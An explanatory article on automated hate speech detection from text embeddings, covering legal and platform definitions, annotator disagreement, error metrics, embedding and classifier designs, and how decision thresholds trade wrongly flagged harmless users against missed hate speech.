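# Automated hate speech detection from text embeddings: wrongly flagged users, decision thresholds and the cost of error

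## What a hate speech detector decides and how it can be wrong

Automated hate speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people for their race, religion, sex or a similar trait. Platforms use it because they carry far more text than people can read. *Countering Online Hate Speech* (Chaudhary, Saxena and Meng, 2021), a survey of the field, cites a study of 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where moderators dealt with only an estimated 17.9% of the attacking comments within a week. Software can score every comment, but it misses some hateful posts and flags some harmless ones.

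To detect hate speech, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, first turns each post into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that represents the text, and texts used in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. A second program, the classifier, uses the embedding to give the post a hate score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the post is more likely to be hateful. The system flags every post that scores at or above a decision threshold chosen by the operator, such as 0.8. Some systems then perform user-level classification, which labels an account, rather than a single post, as a spreader of hate speech. The final step is a sanction, which can range from the removal of one post to the loss of the account.

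Human moderators may or may not be involved. In the semi-automated designs that Chaudhary and colleagues describe, the software acts alone on comments it classifies with high confidence and passes the doubtful ones to moderators, who delete, suspend or ignore. When no moderator reviews a post, much information is lost, because the system treats flagged posts that scored 0.81 and 0.99 the same.

### What counts as hate speech

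A classifier needs a definition of hate speech, but there is no agreed one. *Understanding hate speech*, a public explainer from the United Nations, gives the UN's working definition as any communication, in speech, writing or behaviour, that attacks a person or group on the basis of who they are, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them. The list of identities starts with religion, ethnicity and nationality and ends with "other identity factor", so it covers almost any identity. International human rights law still has no universal definition, according to the same explainer.

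Criminal law, under which a conviction can mean prison, is much narrower. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin. The list omits sex, disability and sexual orientation. The Government of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026), in force since July, defines hatred as an emotion "of an intense and extreme nature" that goes with vilification and detestation. A statement does not meet that standard merely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends. The wording follows existing Supreme Court rulings, according to the Department of Justice Canada news release *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026), and prosecutors must still prove that the speaker promoted hatred wilfully.

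The United States protects far more speech. The First Amendment has no exception for hate speech, as The Future of Free Speech's *Hate Speech and the First Amendment* (2026) explains. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally, the state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to bring it about.

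Platform rules ban much more speech than criminal law does, and they differ from one another. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, based on characteristics such as race, caste, disability, sexual orientation and serious disease. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* has a different list, which includes veteran status and the victims of major violent events. A post that calls military veterans vermin breaks YouTube's rule, which bans comparing a protected group to pests, but does not obviously break Meta's, because veterans are not on its list. A detector that gives the post the same score on both sites and flags it would be right on YouTube and probably wrong on Facebook.

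Platforms also change their rules over time. The Future of Free Speech (2023) recounts that Facebook's first hate speech rule prohibited "singling out" people by identity, and that the company narrowed the rule to "attacks" a year later. The first rule set a much lower bar than the main UN treaty on civil rights, which prohibits incitement. An older version of Meta's current rule banned phrases such as "I hate" and "I don't respect" when aimed at a protected group. The current list omits them, although the preamble still mentions expressions of contempt. A classifier trained on decisions from before that change would keep flagging such phrases. Rules can also differ within one company at the same time. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for advertisements bans slurs in every context, even those where ordinary posts may use them.

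Meta's rule allows people to repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it if their intention is clear, but Meta may remove the post if it isn't. A person who quotes abuse to object to it can therefore lose the post even if Meta applies the rule correctly. Whether that removal is an error depends on whether one judges it by the policy or by what the person meant.

Much of the variation in definitions of hate speech comes from their different purposes. A legislature is deciding whom to punish, while Meta wants people to speak more freely and believes they do so when they aren't attacked for who they are. Some of the variation comes from legal tradition. The Council of the European Union ruled out fully harmonising its members' criminal laws on hate speech because their legal cultures differ too much. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) draws on laws, platform policies and academic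 definitions to break hate speech down into ten yes-or-no questions. It treats two conditions as necessary everywhere: the text targets someone for a protected characteristic, and it is hostile or derogatory towards that target. Even these conditions are not quite universal, since the working definition that Chaudhary and colleagues adopt also includes attacks on people for their opinions.

### Hateful and merely offensive

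Much language is crude, insulting and full of slurs without being hateful in any of these senses. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to separate the two. It defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is intended to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to the group's members. Humiliation alone would not be enough under the Canadian statute. The definition deliberately excludes offensive words used without such hatred or intent, as in rap lyrics, the everyday speech of some African Americans, and teenagers swearing at each other over video games.

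The team started with a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech and sampled about 25,000 tweets containing at least one of them. Three or more paid crowd workers classified each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers gave them a definition of hate speech and told them that no word, however offensive, was enough by itself to make a tweet hate speech. By majority vote, only 5% of the tweets were hate speech, and 76% were offensive but not hate speech. A filter that flagged every tweet containing a listed term as hate speech would therefore have been wrong about nineteen times in twenty.

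Davidson and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels. It used counts of words and short phrases, along with some features of grammar and tone, rather than embeddings, so its exact scores are out of date, but its mistakes are still instructive. A tweet in which a man described himself as gay and praised a film for casting an openly queer actor was not classified as harmless, apparently because of the words "gay" and "queer". A tweet that denied everyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants the right to be alive in the United States was classified as neither hateful nor offensive, since it contained no slur. Davidson and colleagues warned that researchers who conflate hateful and offensive language wrongly treat many people as hate speakers.

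### Four outcomes and the numbers that describe them

A post is either hateful or harmless, and the system either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A flagged hateful post is a true positive, and a flagged harmless post is a false positive. An unflagged hateful post is a false negative, and an unflagged harmless post is a true negative. The same terms apply to users when the system labels accounts.

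Suppose a detector goes through 200 posts, half of them hateful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags: 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are in fact hateful: 80 of 90, or 89%. Researchers often merge precision and recall into a single figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

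F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) ≈ 0.84

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. But F1 weights precision and recall equally and does not count the 90 harmless posts that the system correctly left unflagged. Two detectors with the same F1 can therefore differ widely in how often they wrongly flag harmless users.

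People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The false positive rate is the chance that the system flags a harmless post, while the share of wrong flags is the chance that a flagged post is harmless. In the table, they are 10% (10 of 100) and 11% (10 of 90). They are close by a coincidence of this example, in which half the posts are hateful.

A classifier can wrongly flag only a small share of non-hateful tweets and still be wrong about most of the tweets it flags. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues wrongly marked about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones as hate speech. Its precision for hate speech was 0.44, so 56% of the tweets it marked as hateful were not hateful according to the crowd workers. Hateful tweets made up only about a twentieth of the collection, so the small percentage of other tweets that were wrongly marked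 outnumbered the hateful tweets that the classifier caught.

Average scores can hide a classifier's errors on hate speech. Over all three classes together, the same classifier had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90. For the hate class alone, recall was 0.61, so it missed nearly 40% of the hate speech, and most of the tweets it labelled as hate speech were not. The average was high because the offensive class was large and easier to classify. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label those same tweets. Some later work avoids the averaging problem. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* (2024), on hostile messages among programmers, gives precision, recall and F1 separately for toxic and non-toxic texts.

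### Wrong according to whom

All these measures require reference labels, which for hate speech come from people. A false positive in a published result is a post that the system flagged but the human annotators did not consider hateful. An error therefore means a disagreement with the human label, which may itself be poor.

Sometimes the annotators make mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found two tweets wrongly labelled as hate speech. One applied a vulgar word to curiosity, which the annotators perhaps took for a person, and the other attacked the name of the Washington Redskins football team as racist. The annotators also missed a tweet about "subhuman trash" that the classifier correctly flagged as hate speech, and the scoring counts that flag as a false positive.

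Carelessness explains only part of it. Of the tweets in that dataset, 5% were labeled hate speech by majority vote but only 1.3% by unanimous vote. The annotators were therefore unanimous on roughly a quarter of the tweets labeled hate speech, compared with about 70% of those labeled offensive. The crowdsourcing company's overall agreement score of 92% is a poor measure of agreement on hate speech, the class that matters most here.

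The boundary between hateful and offensive is also a weak spot in HateXplain, a later dataset of posts that annotators sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of all disagreement in the dataset is between hateful and offensive, compared with the third expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. Annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the offensive posts and 35.5% of the normal ones. A model trained to imitate each annotator separately had an accuracy of only 0.245 on the offensive posts with disagreement. Another model had a confidence of 0.710 in its mistakes at the boundary between hateful and offensive, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people would agree about the post.

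More careful annotators would not solve the problem either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, reviews research showing that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the text, and that in a related language task it persisted as researchers collected more ratings. What people find offensive also depends on their own beliefs and identities. The workers in the 2017 study tended to call racist and homophobic words hateful and sexist ones merely offensive, and a classifier trained on their votes learns the same tendency.

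A model's reported error rate can be much lower when its predictions are compared with the raters' majority vote instead of with each individual rating. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that helps online communities send disputed cases to a panel of moderators. The system includes a model that predicts toxicity, a broader category than hate speech. In a test on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, the model was wrong 18.1% of the time against the individual ratings and 13.1% against the majority vote. The second rate is more than a quarter lower because the majority vote leaves out dissenting ratings, along with the model's errors on them.

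The table of 200 posts can be used to estimate roughly how sensitive such figures are to individual votes. Suppose that three annotators labelled each post and that ten of the 80 correctly flagged posts were labelled hateful by two votes to one. If one annotator in the majority had voted the other way on each of those ten posts, they would have been labelled harmless. The detector would then have 20 false positives among 110 harmless posts, so its false positive rate would rise from 10% to 18% and its precision would fall from 89% to 78%. Ten split votes in 80 is a modest assumption, given how few of the hate labels in the 2017 data were unanimous.

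Datasets also differ in the definitions given to their annotators, which is another source of uncertainty. Girón and colleagues review studies in which classifiers that did well on posts from their own dataset did much worse on posts from another, partly because they had learned one project's labelling habits and characteristic words. A platform that adopts a published detector faces the same problem, because the published error rate measures agreement with a different rule from the platform's own.

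Some researchers no longer require a single right answer for each post. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes the Learning with Disagreements competitions, where a system can predict how the annotators' votes will divide, and the organisers measure how far the prediction is from the actual split. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, the split is 0.6 to 0.4. A system that predicts 0.9 to 0.1 is off by 0.3 on each side, and the organisers' measure adds these to give a distance of 0.6. This is a fairer test of whether a model has captured a divided opinion, but the platform must still decide whether to penalise someone for a post that three in five people find hateful.

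## How a text becomes an embedding and then a hate score

### From tokens to a single vector

Converting a post into an embedding usually starts with cleaning the text. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, for example, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) removed hyperlinks and replaced emojis with their names. This step can lose important information. If someone writes "this is disgusting" above a link to a racist article, removing the link leaves only those three words.

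The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a language model from 2018, breaks any word outside its vocabulary into smaller pieces, so it can still process a misspelled slur. Each token starts with a fixed vector, and each successive layer of the model adjusts that vector based on the vectors of the surrounding tokens. The word "trash" therefore ends up with different vectors in "take out the trash" and "those people are trash".

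Each token now has its own vector, but the classifier needs one vector per post. Combining the token vectors is called pooling. A common method is to average them, which turns 20 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (Kshirsagar, Cukuvac and colleagues, 2018) also takes the highest value in each position, so that a single striking word is not lost in the average. Some systems use just one token's vector. For BERT, *HatePrototypes* (2025) uses the vector of a special marker that represents the whole text. For models that generate text, such as LLaMA, it uses the last token's vector. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text.

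When token vectors are averaged, a long quotation can outweigh a short comment on it. If a user quotes a 30-word insult and adds "this is vile", and each word is one token, the user's own words supply only three of the 33 vectors in the average. The model's layers carry some of the condemnation into the vectors of the quoted words, but not necessarily enough to offset the insult.

### From the vector to a hate score

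The simplest common classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the embedding, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and w·x is the sum of each number in the embedding multiplied by its matching weight. The score is 0.5 when the total, w·x + b, is 0. It is near 1 for large positive totals and near 0 for large negative totals.

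Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The topic number is high when a text is about immigrants, and the abuse number is high when it contains abusive words. The stance number is slightly positive when the writer agrees with the abuse and slightly negative when the writer condemns it. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely has such a neat meaning.) With weights of 1.5, 3 and 1 and a constant of −2.2, three posts might score as follows:

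| Post | Embedding | w·x + b | Hate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult against immigrants | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reply that quotes the insult and condemns it | (0.9, 0.8, −0.1) | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| News item about immigration | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | −0.55 | 0.37 |

For the insult, the total is 1.5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 − 2.2 = 1.65. At a decision threshold of 0.8, the system flags both the insult and the reply. The two posts differ only in the stance number, which is small and has a small weight.

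The weights come from training on labelled posts. For each post, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. The penalty for the insult is 0.18. If annotators labelled the reply harmless, its penalty is 1.66, because the classifier gave "harmless" a probability of 0.19. Many such replies in the training data would increase the weight on stance. If there are few, the weights change little, since topic and abuse are enough to classify most posts.

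Because hateful posts are rarer in the training data, designers can also make errors on them count for more. In the English data of Vaičiukynas and colleagues, 27% of the texts were hateful or offensive, and each counted about 2.7 times as much as a harmless text. Such weighting tends to raise the scores of harmless texts too.

Other classifiers can replace logistic regression. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a competition entry on reclaimed slurs, feeds the embedding through a small neural network with layers of 16 and 8 units before the same squeezing function. Vaičiukynas and colleagues used CatBoost, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. *HatePrototypes* averages the vectors of all hateful training posts and, separately, those of all non-hateful ones, then classifies a new post only by its similarity to each average.

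### From word counts to BERT

Early detectors mostly counted words. Their vectors had one entry for every word in the vocabulary, almost all of them zero, and a swearword with one letter changed counted as a new word. In 2015, *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings*, by Djuric, Zhou and colleagues, tested much shorter vectors on comments from Yahoo Finance. Editors had labelled 56,280 comments as hateful and 895,456 as clean, and the vocabulary was 304,427 words. The paper used paragraph2vec, which gives each word and each comment a vector and adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting a word from its neighbours. This produced 200 numbers for each comment, which logistic regression turned into a score.

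The team reported AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The embeddings scored only slightly higher than word counts, 0.80 against 0.79, but they also needed less memory and training time. They grouped words by use, so the nearest neighbours of one disguised swearword were other swearwords, including "chit", which the team counted as a success. But "chit" can also mean a receipt, and paragraph2vec gives the word the same vector in both uses.

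Kshirsagar and colleagues built their detector from ready-made word vectors of this kind and tested it on the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. Overall F1 rose from 0.90 to 0.92. For the hate class, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but recall fell from 0.61 to 0.41 and F1 from 0.51 to 0.49. The newer detector also ignored word order. "Bigots attack Muslims" and "Muslims attack bigots" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same average and the same highest values.

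BERT removed that limitation by giving a word a different vector in each context. It learns by filling in hidden words in a text. Developers can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on text labelled for hate speech, which changes the embeddings along with the classifier.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily protect harmless users from being wrongly flagged. *Hate speech detection using static BERT embeddings* (Rajput, Punn and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset of 998 YouTube and Reddit comments, 565 of them harmless. A fine-tuned BERT from an earlier study had wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless comments, or about 145. Rajput and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for each word into a single vector, fed these to a separate network, and wrongly flagged 17%, or about 96. The dataset is small, but the difference of about 50 harmless comments hardly shows in the F1 scores, which were 79%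 and 80%.

### Four designs and what they cost

Developers now choose among four main designs. The cheapest keeps the embedding model frozen, meaning unchanged, and trains only a light classifier on its embeddings. A platform can compute each embedding once, store it and use it for several tasks, and it retrains only the classifier when its rules change. *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (2026) warns that frozen embeddings can obscure subtle, context-dependent signals, because the embeddings of texts from different classes may overlap.

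A fine-tuned encoder, such as an adapted BERT, can pick up more of those signals, but changing the rules means retraining the whole model. Retraining need not take long. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters, in 49 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Developers build larger embedding models by retraining a text-generating large language model with contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. NV-Embed, for instance, is built from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B. Platforms can use such a model unchanged or fine-tune it, but it is slow. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) reports that NV-Embed processed 184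 texts a second and used 62 gigabytes of graphics memory, while E5, with 560 million parameters, processed 1,225 a second and used 12 gigabytes. At those speeds, a million posts would take about an hour and a half with NV-Embed and 14 minutes with E5.

In the last design, the operator gives a large language model the post and written instructions, with no separate classifier. The prompt in *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of comments in Roman Urdu, contains definitions of two categories and an instruction to output only 0 or 1. This design requires no labelled data, and the operator can change the rule by rewriting the prompt. But with only a 0 or 1, the operator has no hate score on which to set a threshold. Girón and colleagues recovered a score from the probabilities that their model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

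Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen compared three of these designs on chat messages from the game Dota 2, where the task was to find toxic messages. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall that they report:

| Design | Harmless messages flagged | Toxic messages missed | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen embeddings, light classifier | 3% | 39% | $0.50 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 4% | 8% | $5 |
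| GPT-4, prompt without examples | 9% | 9% | about $1,400 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt without examples | 24% | 16% | $1,400 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt with five examples | 46% | 6% | $1,360 |

The comparison isn't quite fair. DistilBERT was trained on messages from the same game, while the light classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments. The GPT models were tested on only 100 messages, 68 of them harmless, and are now several generations old, so their prices and error rates don't carry over to current models. As the bottom row shows, GPT-3.5 caught more toxic messages with five examples in the prompt, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones.

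Embeddings remain in use mainly because they cost less than large language models. They can also be combined with other methods. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose a chain in which a word filter removes the most blatant abuse, then a classifier on embeddings decides the messages it scores below 5% or above 95%. Only the messages in between go to a large language model, and the hardest of those go to a person.

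### Six embedding models in three languages

Vaičiukynas and colleagues tested how far frozen embeddings can go. They ran six multilingual models on 12,054 Lithuanian comments, 163,187 Russian ones and 360,493 English texts, with the same CatBoost classifier each time. They set the threshold where the false positive rate equals the share of hateful texts missed, so a single percentage describes both errors:

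| Embedding model | Numbers per text | Lithuanian | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| potion | 256 | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| gemma | 768 | 26% | 11% | 24% |
| bge | 1,024 | 21% | 9% | 26% |
| snow | 1,024 | 21% | 9% | 24% |
| jina | 1,024 | 19% | 9% | 25% |
| e5 | 1,024 | 21% | 8% | 23% |

The best model in each language still wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless texts in Lithuanian, 8% in Russian and 23% in English. An operator could lower these figures by raising the threshold, but would then miss more hateful texts. No model was best in all three languages. The jina model did best in Lithuanian, perhaps because its developers had tuned it on Latvian, a closely related language.

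The Russian labels mark toxic comments in general, which often contain obvious swearwords, so the Russian result does not mean that hate speech is easier to find in Russian. The English collection merges many datasets with different definitions, and Vaičiukynas and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its weaker results.

Compressing the embeddings to 64 numbers barely reduced performance. For jina in Lithuanian, AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.877, with a sixteenth of the storage. Training only on hateful texts made detection much less accurate. The best detector trained this way classified 64% of the Lithuanian comments correctly, compared with 81% for CatBoost, which also learned from harmless texts.

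### Fine-tuned embeddings on unfamiliar data

Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned four embedding models to detect implicit hate, which uses hints, sarcasm or coded terms instead of slurs. They compared the models with earlier detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and the non-hateful class. The new embeddings made little difference when a model was tested on the same dataset it was fine-tuned on. On tweets from American extremist groups, the best model, Jasper, scored 81.7, 1.10 points above the previous record. On a second dataset, of posts from Reddit and Twitter, the best embedding model scored 1.83 points below the record.

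They made far more difference on unfamiliar data. After training on the extremist tweets, NV-Embed scored 84.8 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minorities. That beat the earlier record of 64.5 by 20.35 points. This is the most favourable case, and machine-written statements may be more uniform than real posts. The gain was a little over nine points on two other unfamiliar datasets.

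Much of the improvement came without fine-tuning. A classifier trained on embeddings from a frozen NV-Embed scored 76.6 on ToxiGen, about 12 points above the old record. Ordinary text generators of similar size did worse even after fine-tuning (Qwen3-8B scored 71.4), which suggests that contrastive training helps.

On the extremist tweets, fine-tuning raised NV-Embed's recall from 69% to 80%, but it also raised the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged from 10% to 14%. Macro F1 improved by 1.4 points, a figure that doesn't show the increase in false positives.

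### Embeddings beside large language models

Large language models trained for the task are now slightly more accurate than BERT-type encoders on some research datasets. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, trained several models on a merged collection of about 54,680 posts. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b classified 87.9% correctly, and RoBERTa, an improved BERT, 87.2%. However, RoBERTa ranked the posts better, with an AUC of 0.918 against 0.858, which may matter more to an operator choosing a strict threshold. All the models performed poorly on a dataset rich in implicit hate, where the best accuracy was 75.7%.

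Prompting models without training them gives more mixed results. Girón and colleagues tried it with eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. On a large dataset called Measuring Hate Speech, the prompted models had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70, while a BERT model fine-tuned on that dataset reached 0.87. On HateCheck, a set of constructed test sentences that includes negation and counterspeech, the prompted models scored between 0.72 and 0.88, while the same BERT model dropped to 0.66. BERT had apparently learned more about its training dataset than about hate speech in general.

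Fine-tuned language models usually did well on both. In one run, however, a model with 24 billion parameters trained on HateXplain had an AUC of 0.92 on that dataset but 0.52 on HateCheck, which is hardly better than guessing.

Two other studies support training over prompting. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a trained model with 4 billion parameters clearly beat the same model with only a prompt, and adding examples to the prompt did not help. In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), light fine-tuning improved all six models tested on Roman Urdu, and the best F1 was 0.94. Girón and colleagues and Nge and colleagues tested much smaller models than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do considerably better from a prompt alone.

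The designs also make different mistakes. *SarcasTraps* (2026) tested both on sarcastic posts in Turkish. The main weakness of the fine-tuned encoders was low recall, meaning that they missed sarcastic hate. Prompted language models had a different pattern of errors, and the study examined the harmless sarcastic posts they had labelled hateful. Replacing an encoder with a prompted model could therefore change which users the system wrongly flags, even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

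### Why closeness can mislead

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the three-number example above, the cosine is 0.99 between the insult and the reply condemning it and 0.81 between the insult and the news item, so the reply is much closer to the insult than the news item is.

Text embeddings tend to capture a text's topic better than its negation or stance. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that common definitions of text similarity reward a shared topic and ignore negation, so a sentence about the colour of a horse counts as similar to its own denial. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tested search instructions that ask for arguments on one side of a question. Deleting the verbs that expressed the stance hardly changed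 the similarities. Fine-tuning made the models more sensitive to stance, but they then retrieved more unsuitable arguments of another kind, probably because they represented the topic less accurately. Neither study measured errors on hate speech, but a hate speech classifier needs information about negation and stance, which a frozen embedding may not contain.

Shared profanity also makes texts' embeddings more similar, as the neighbours of the swearword in the Yahoo example showed. Someone swearing about a late train can use the same words as someone abusing a minority. The two texts differ in their target, which may be named by a single word.

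The names of groups have their own effect. When Kshirsagar and colleagues grouped the words that most influenced their detector, "jewish" and "islamic" landed in a cluster with "bomb" and "murderous". Some of its false positives seemed to come from user names, which the detector had learned instead of the meaning of the tweets. Cheremetiev and colleagues found a similar problem in their much newer NV-Embed classifier. They gave it one insult with different targets:

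| Statement | Hate score |
|---|---|
| Jews are stupid | 0.69 |
| Muslims are stupid | 0.68 |
| Black people are stupid | 0.65 |
| Gay are stupid | 0.55 |
| White people are stupid | 0.53 |
| They are stupid | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the system would flag the insult against only three of the five named groups, although a rule such as Meta's protects people of every race, religion and sexual orientation. All these statements are insults, so their scores alone do not show that the system flags harmless posts. But the same classifier tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful. People who often write about these subjects are therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, including by systems that average a user's embeddings.

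A classifier can still separate two texts with similar embeddings by putting a large weight on a small difference between them. If the weight on stance in the example were 10 instead of 1, the insult would score 0.93 and the reply 0.63, and only the insult would pass the threshold of 0.8. The classifier can learn such a weight only if the embedding contains the difference and the training data includes enough correctly labeled replies of this kind.

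A system can also check for stance directly. Girón and colleagues gave language models a checklist of ten questions, including whether the writer endorses the hateful message or is quoting or satirising it. With the full checklist, models of 3 billion parameters or more had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.96 on HateCheck, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 for a plain prompt. The results don't show how much of that gain came from the question about endorsement.

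## Setting the threshold and calibrating the score

An operator can change the decision threshold without retraining the classifier. But a change that reduces the number of wrongly flagged users usually lets more hate speech through.

### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 posts and, for simplicity, gives only five different scores:

| Hate score | Posts | Hateful | Harmless |
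|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 0.97 | 100 | 97 | 3 |

Nearly a third of these posts are hateful, a much larger share than on most platforms. The scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies: of the 100 posts scored 0.85, 85 are hateful. Four possible thresholds give these results:

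| Threshold | Harmless flagged | Hateful missed | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 118 | 30 | 17% | 90% | 71% | 0.792 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 70 | 8% | 78% | 81% | 0.791 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 130 | 3% | 58% | 91% | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 215 | 0.4% | 31% | 97% | 0.471 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 40 harmless posts from being flagged but lets 60 more hateful ones through. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some harmless posts have the same scores as hateful ones.

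Researchers usually draw this trade-off as a curve. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at each threshold. In the example, it rises from a recall of 31% at a false positive rate of 0.4% to a recall of 90% at 17%. The better a classifier separates the two classes, the more steeply its curve rises, and the area under the curve is the AUC introduced earlier. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and in the example precision falls from 97% to 71% as recall rises from 31% to 90%.

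Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold the operator picks, but AUC doesn't, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, reports both kinds of measure for this reason. A classifier with a high AUC can still wrongly flag many harmless users if the operator sets the threshold too low.

### Four ways to choose a threshold

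The simplest threshold is 0.5. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard training methods use it implicitly because they are designed to maximize accuracy. If the scores are calibrated, 0.5 gives the fewest errors, because the system flags only posts that are more likely hateful than not. In the example, it produces 128 errors, compared with 148 at either 0.4 or 0.8. But using it means treating a wrongly flagged user and a missed hateful post as equally bad, and few operators would say they are.

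Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged posts plus the number of hateful posts. Flagging one more post with a calibrated score of s adds, on average, 2s to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the classifier can reach, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved. In the example the highest F1 is 0.792, so the threshold is 0.396 and the system flags even the posts scored 0.4. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, F1 rises by 0.001 and the number of wrongly flagged posts rises from 58 to 118.

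The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it cannot exceed 0.5 when the scores are calibrated. It also depends on the other posts in the collection. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a post with a 0.1 probability of being hate speech is flagged if no other post in the batch has a higher probability. In a large batch where all the other posts have a probability of 0.5, the threshold is about a third and the same post is not flagged. If a classifier cannot tell posts apart and gives them all the same score, the rule flags every post.

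Researchers find the threshold that maximises F1 by trying many values on labelled texts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine detectors on texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups. The best threshold differed widely between detectors. For some, such as TweetHate, F1 hardly changed over a broad range of thresholds. For Google's Perspective and OpenAI's omni-moderation, it fell more steeply on either side of the best value, and two older BERT detectors did well only in a narrow range of low thresholds. An operator who switches detectors but keeps the old threshold could therefore get very different results.

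The thresholds with the best overall F1 worked badly for texts about one group, gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. One text that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". Becker and colleagues blame their own thresholds, because the problem did not appear when they ran the same test on the results of the study they were replicating.

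An operator who mainly wants to protect harmless users can instead cap the false positive rate by choosing a threshold that only, say, 1% of a large sample of harmless posts reach. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, sets its threshold this way using 80,000 documents written by people. It uses a threshold only if the sample is expected to contain at least 25 false positives, because an estimate based on fewer would depend too much on chance. By that standard, a 1% cap requires 2,500 harmless posts and a 0.1% cap requires 25,000.

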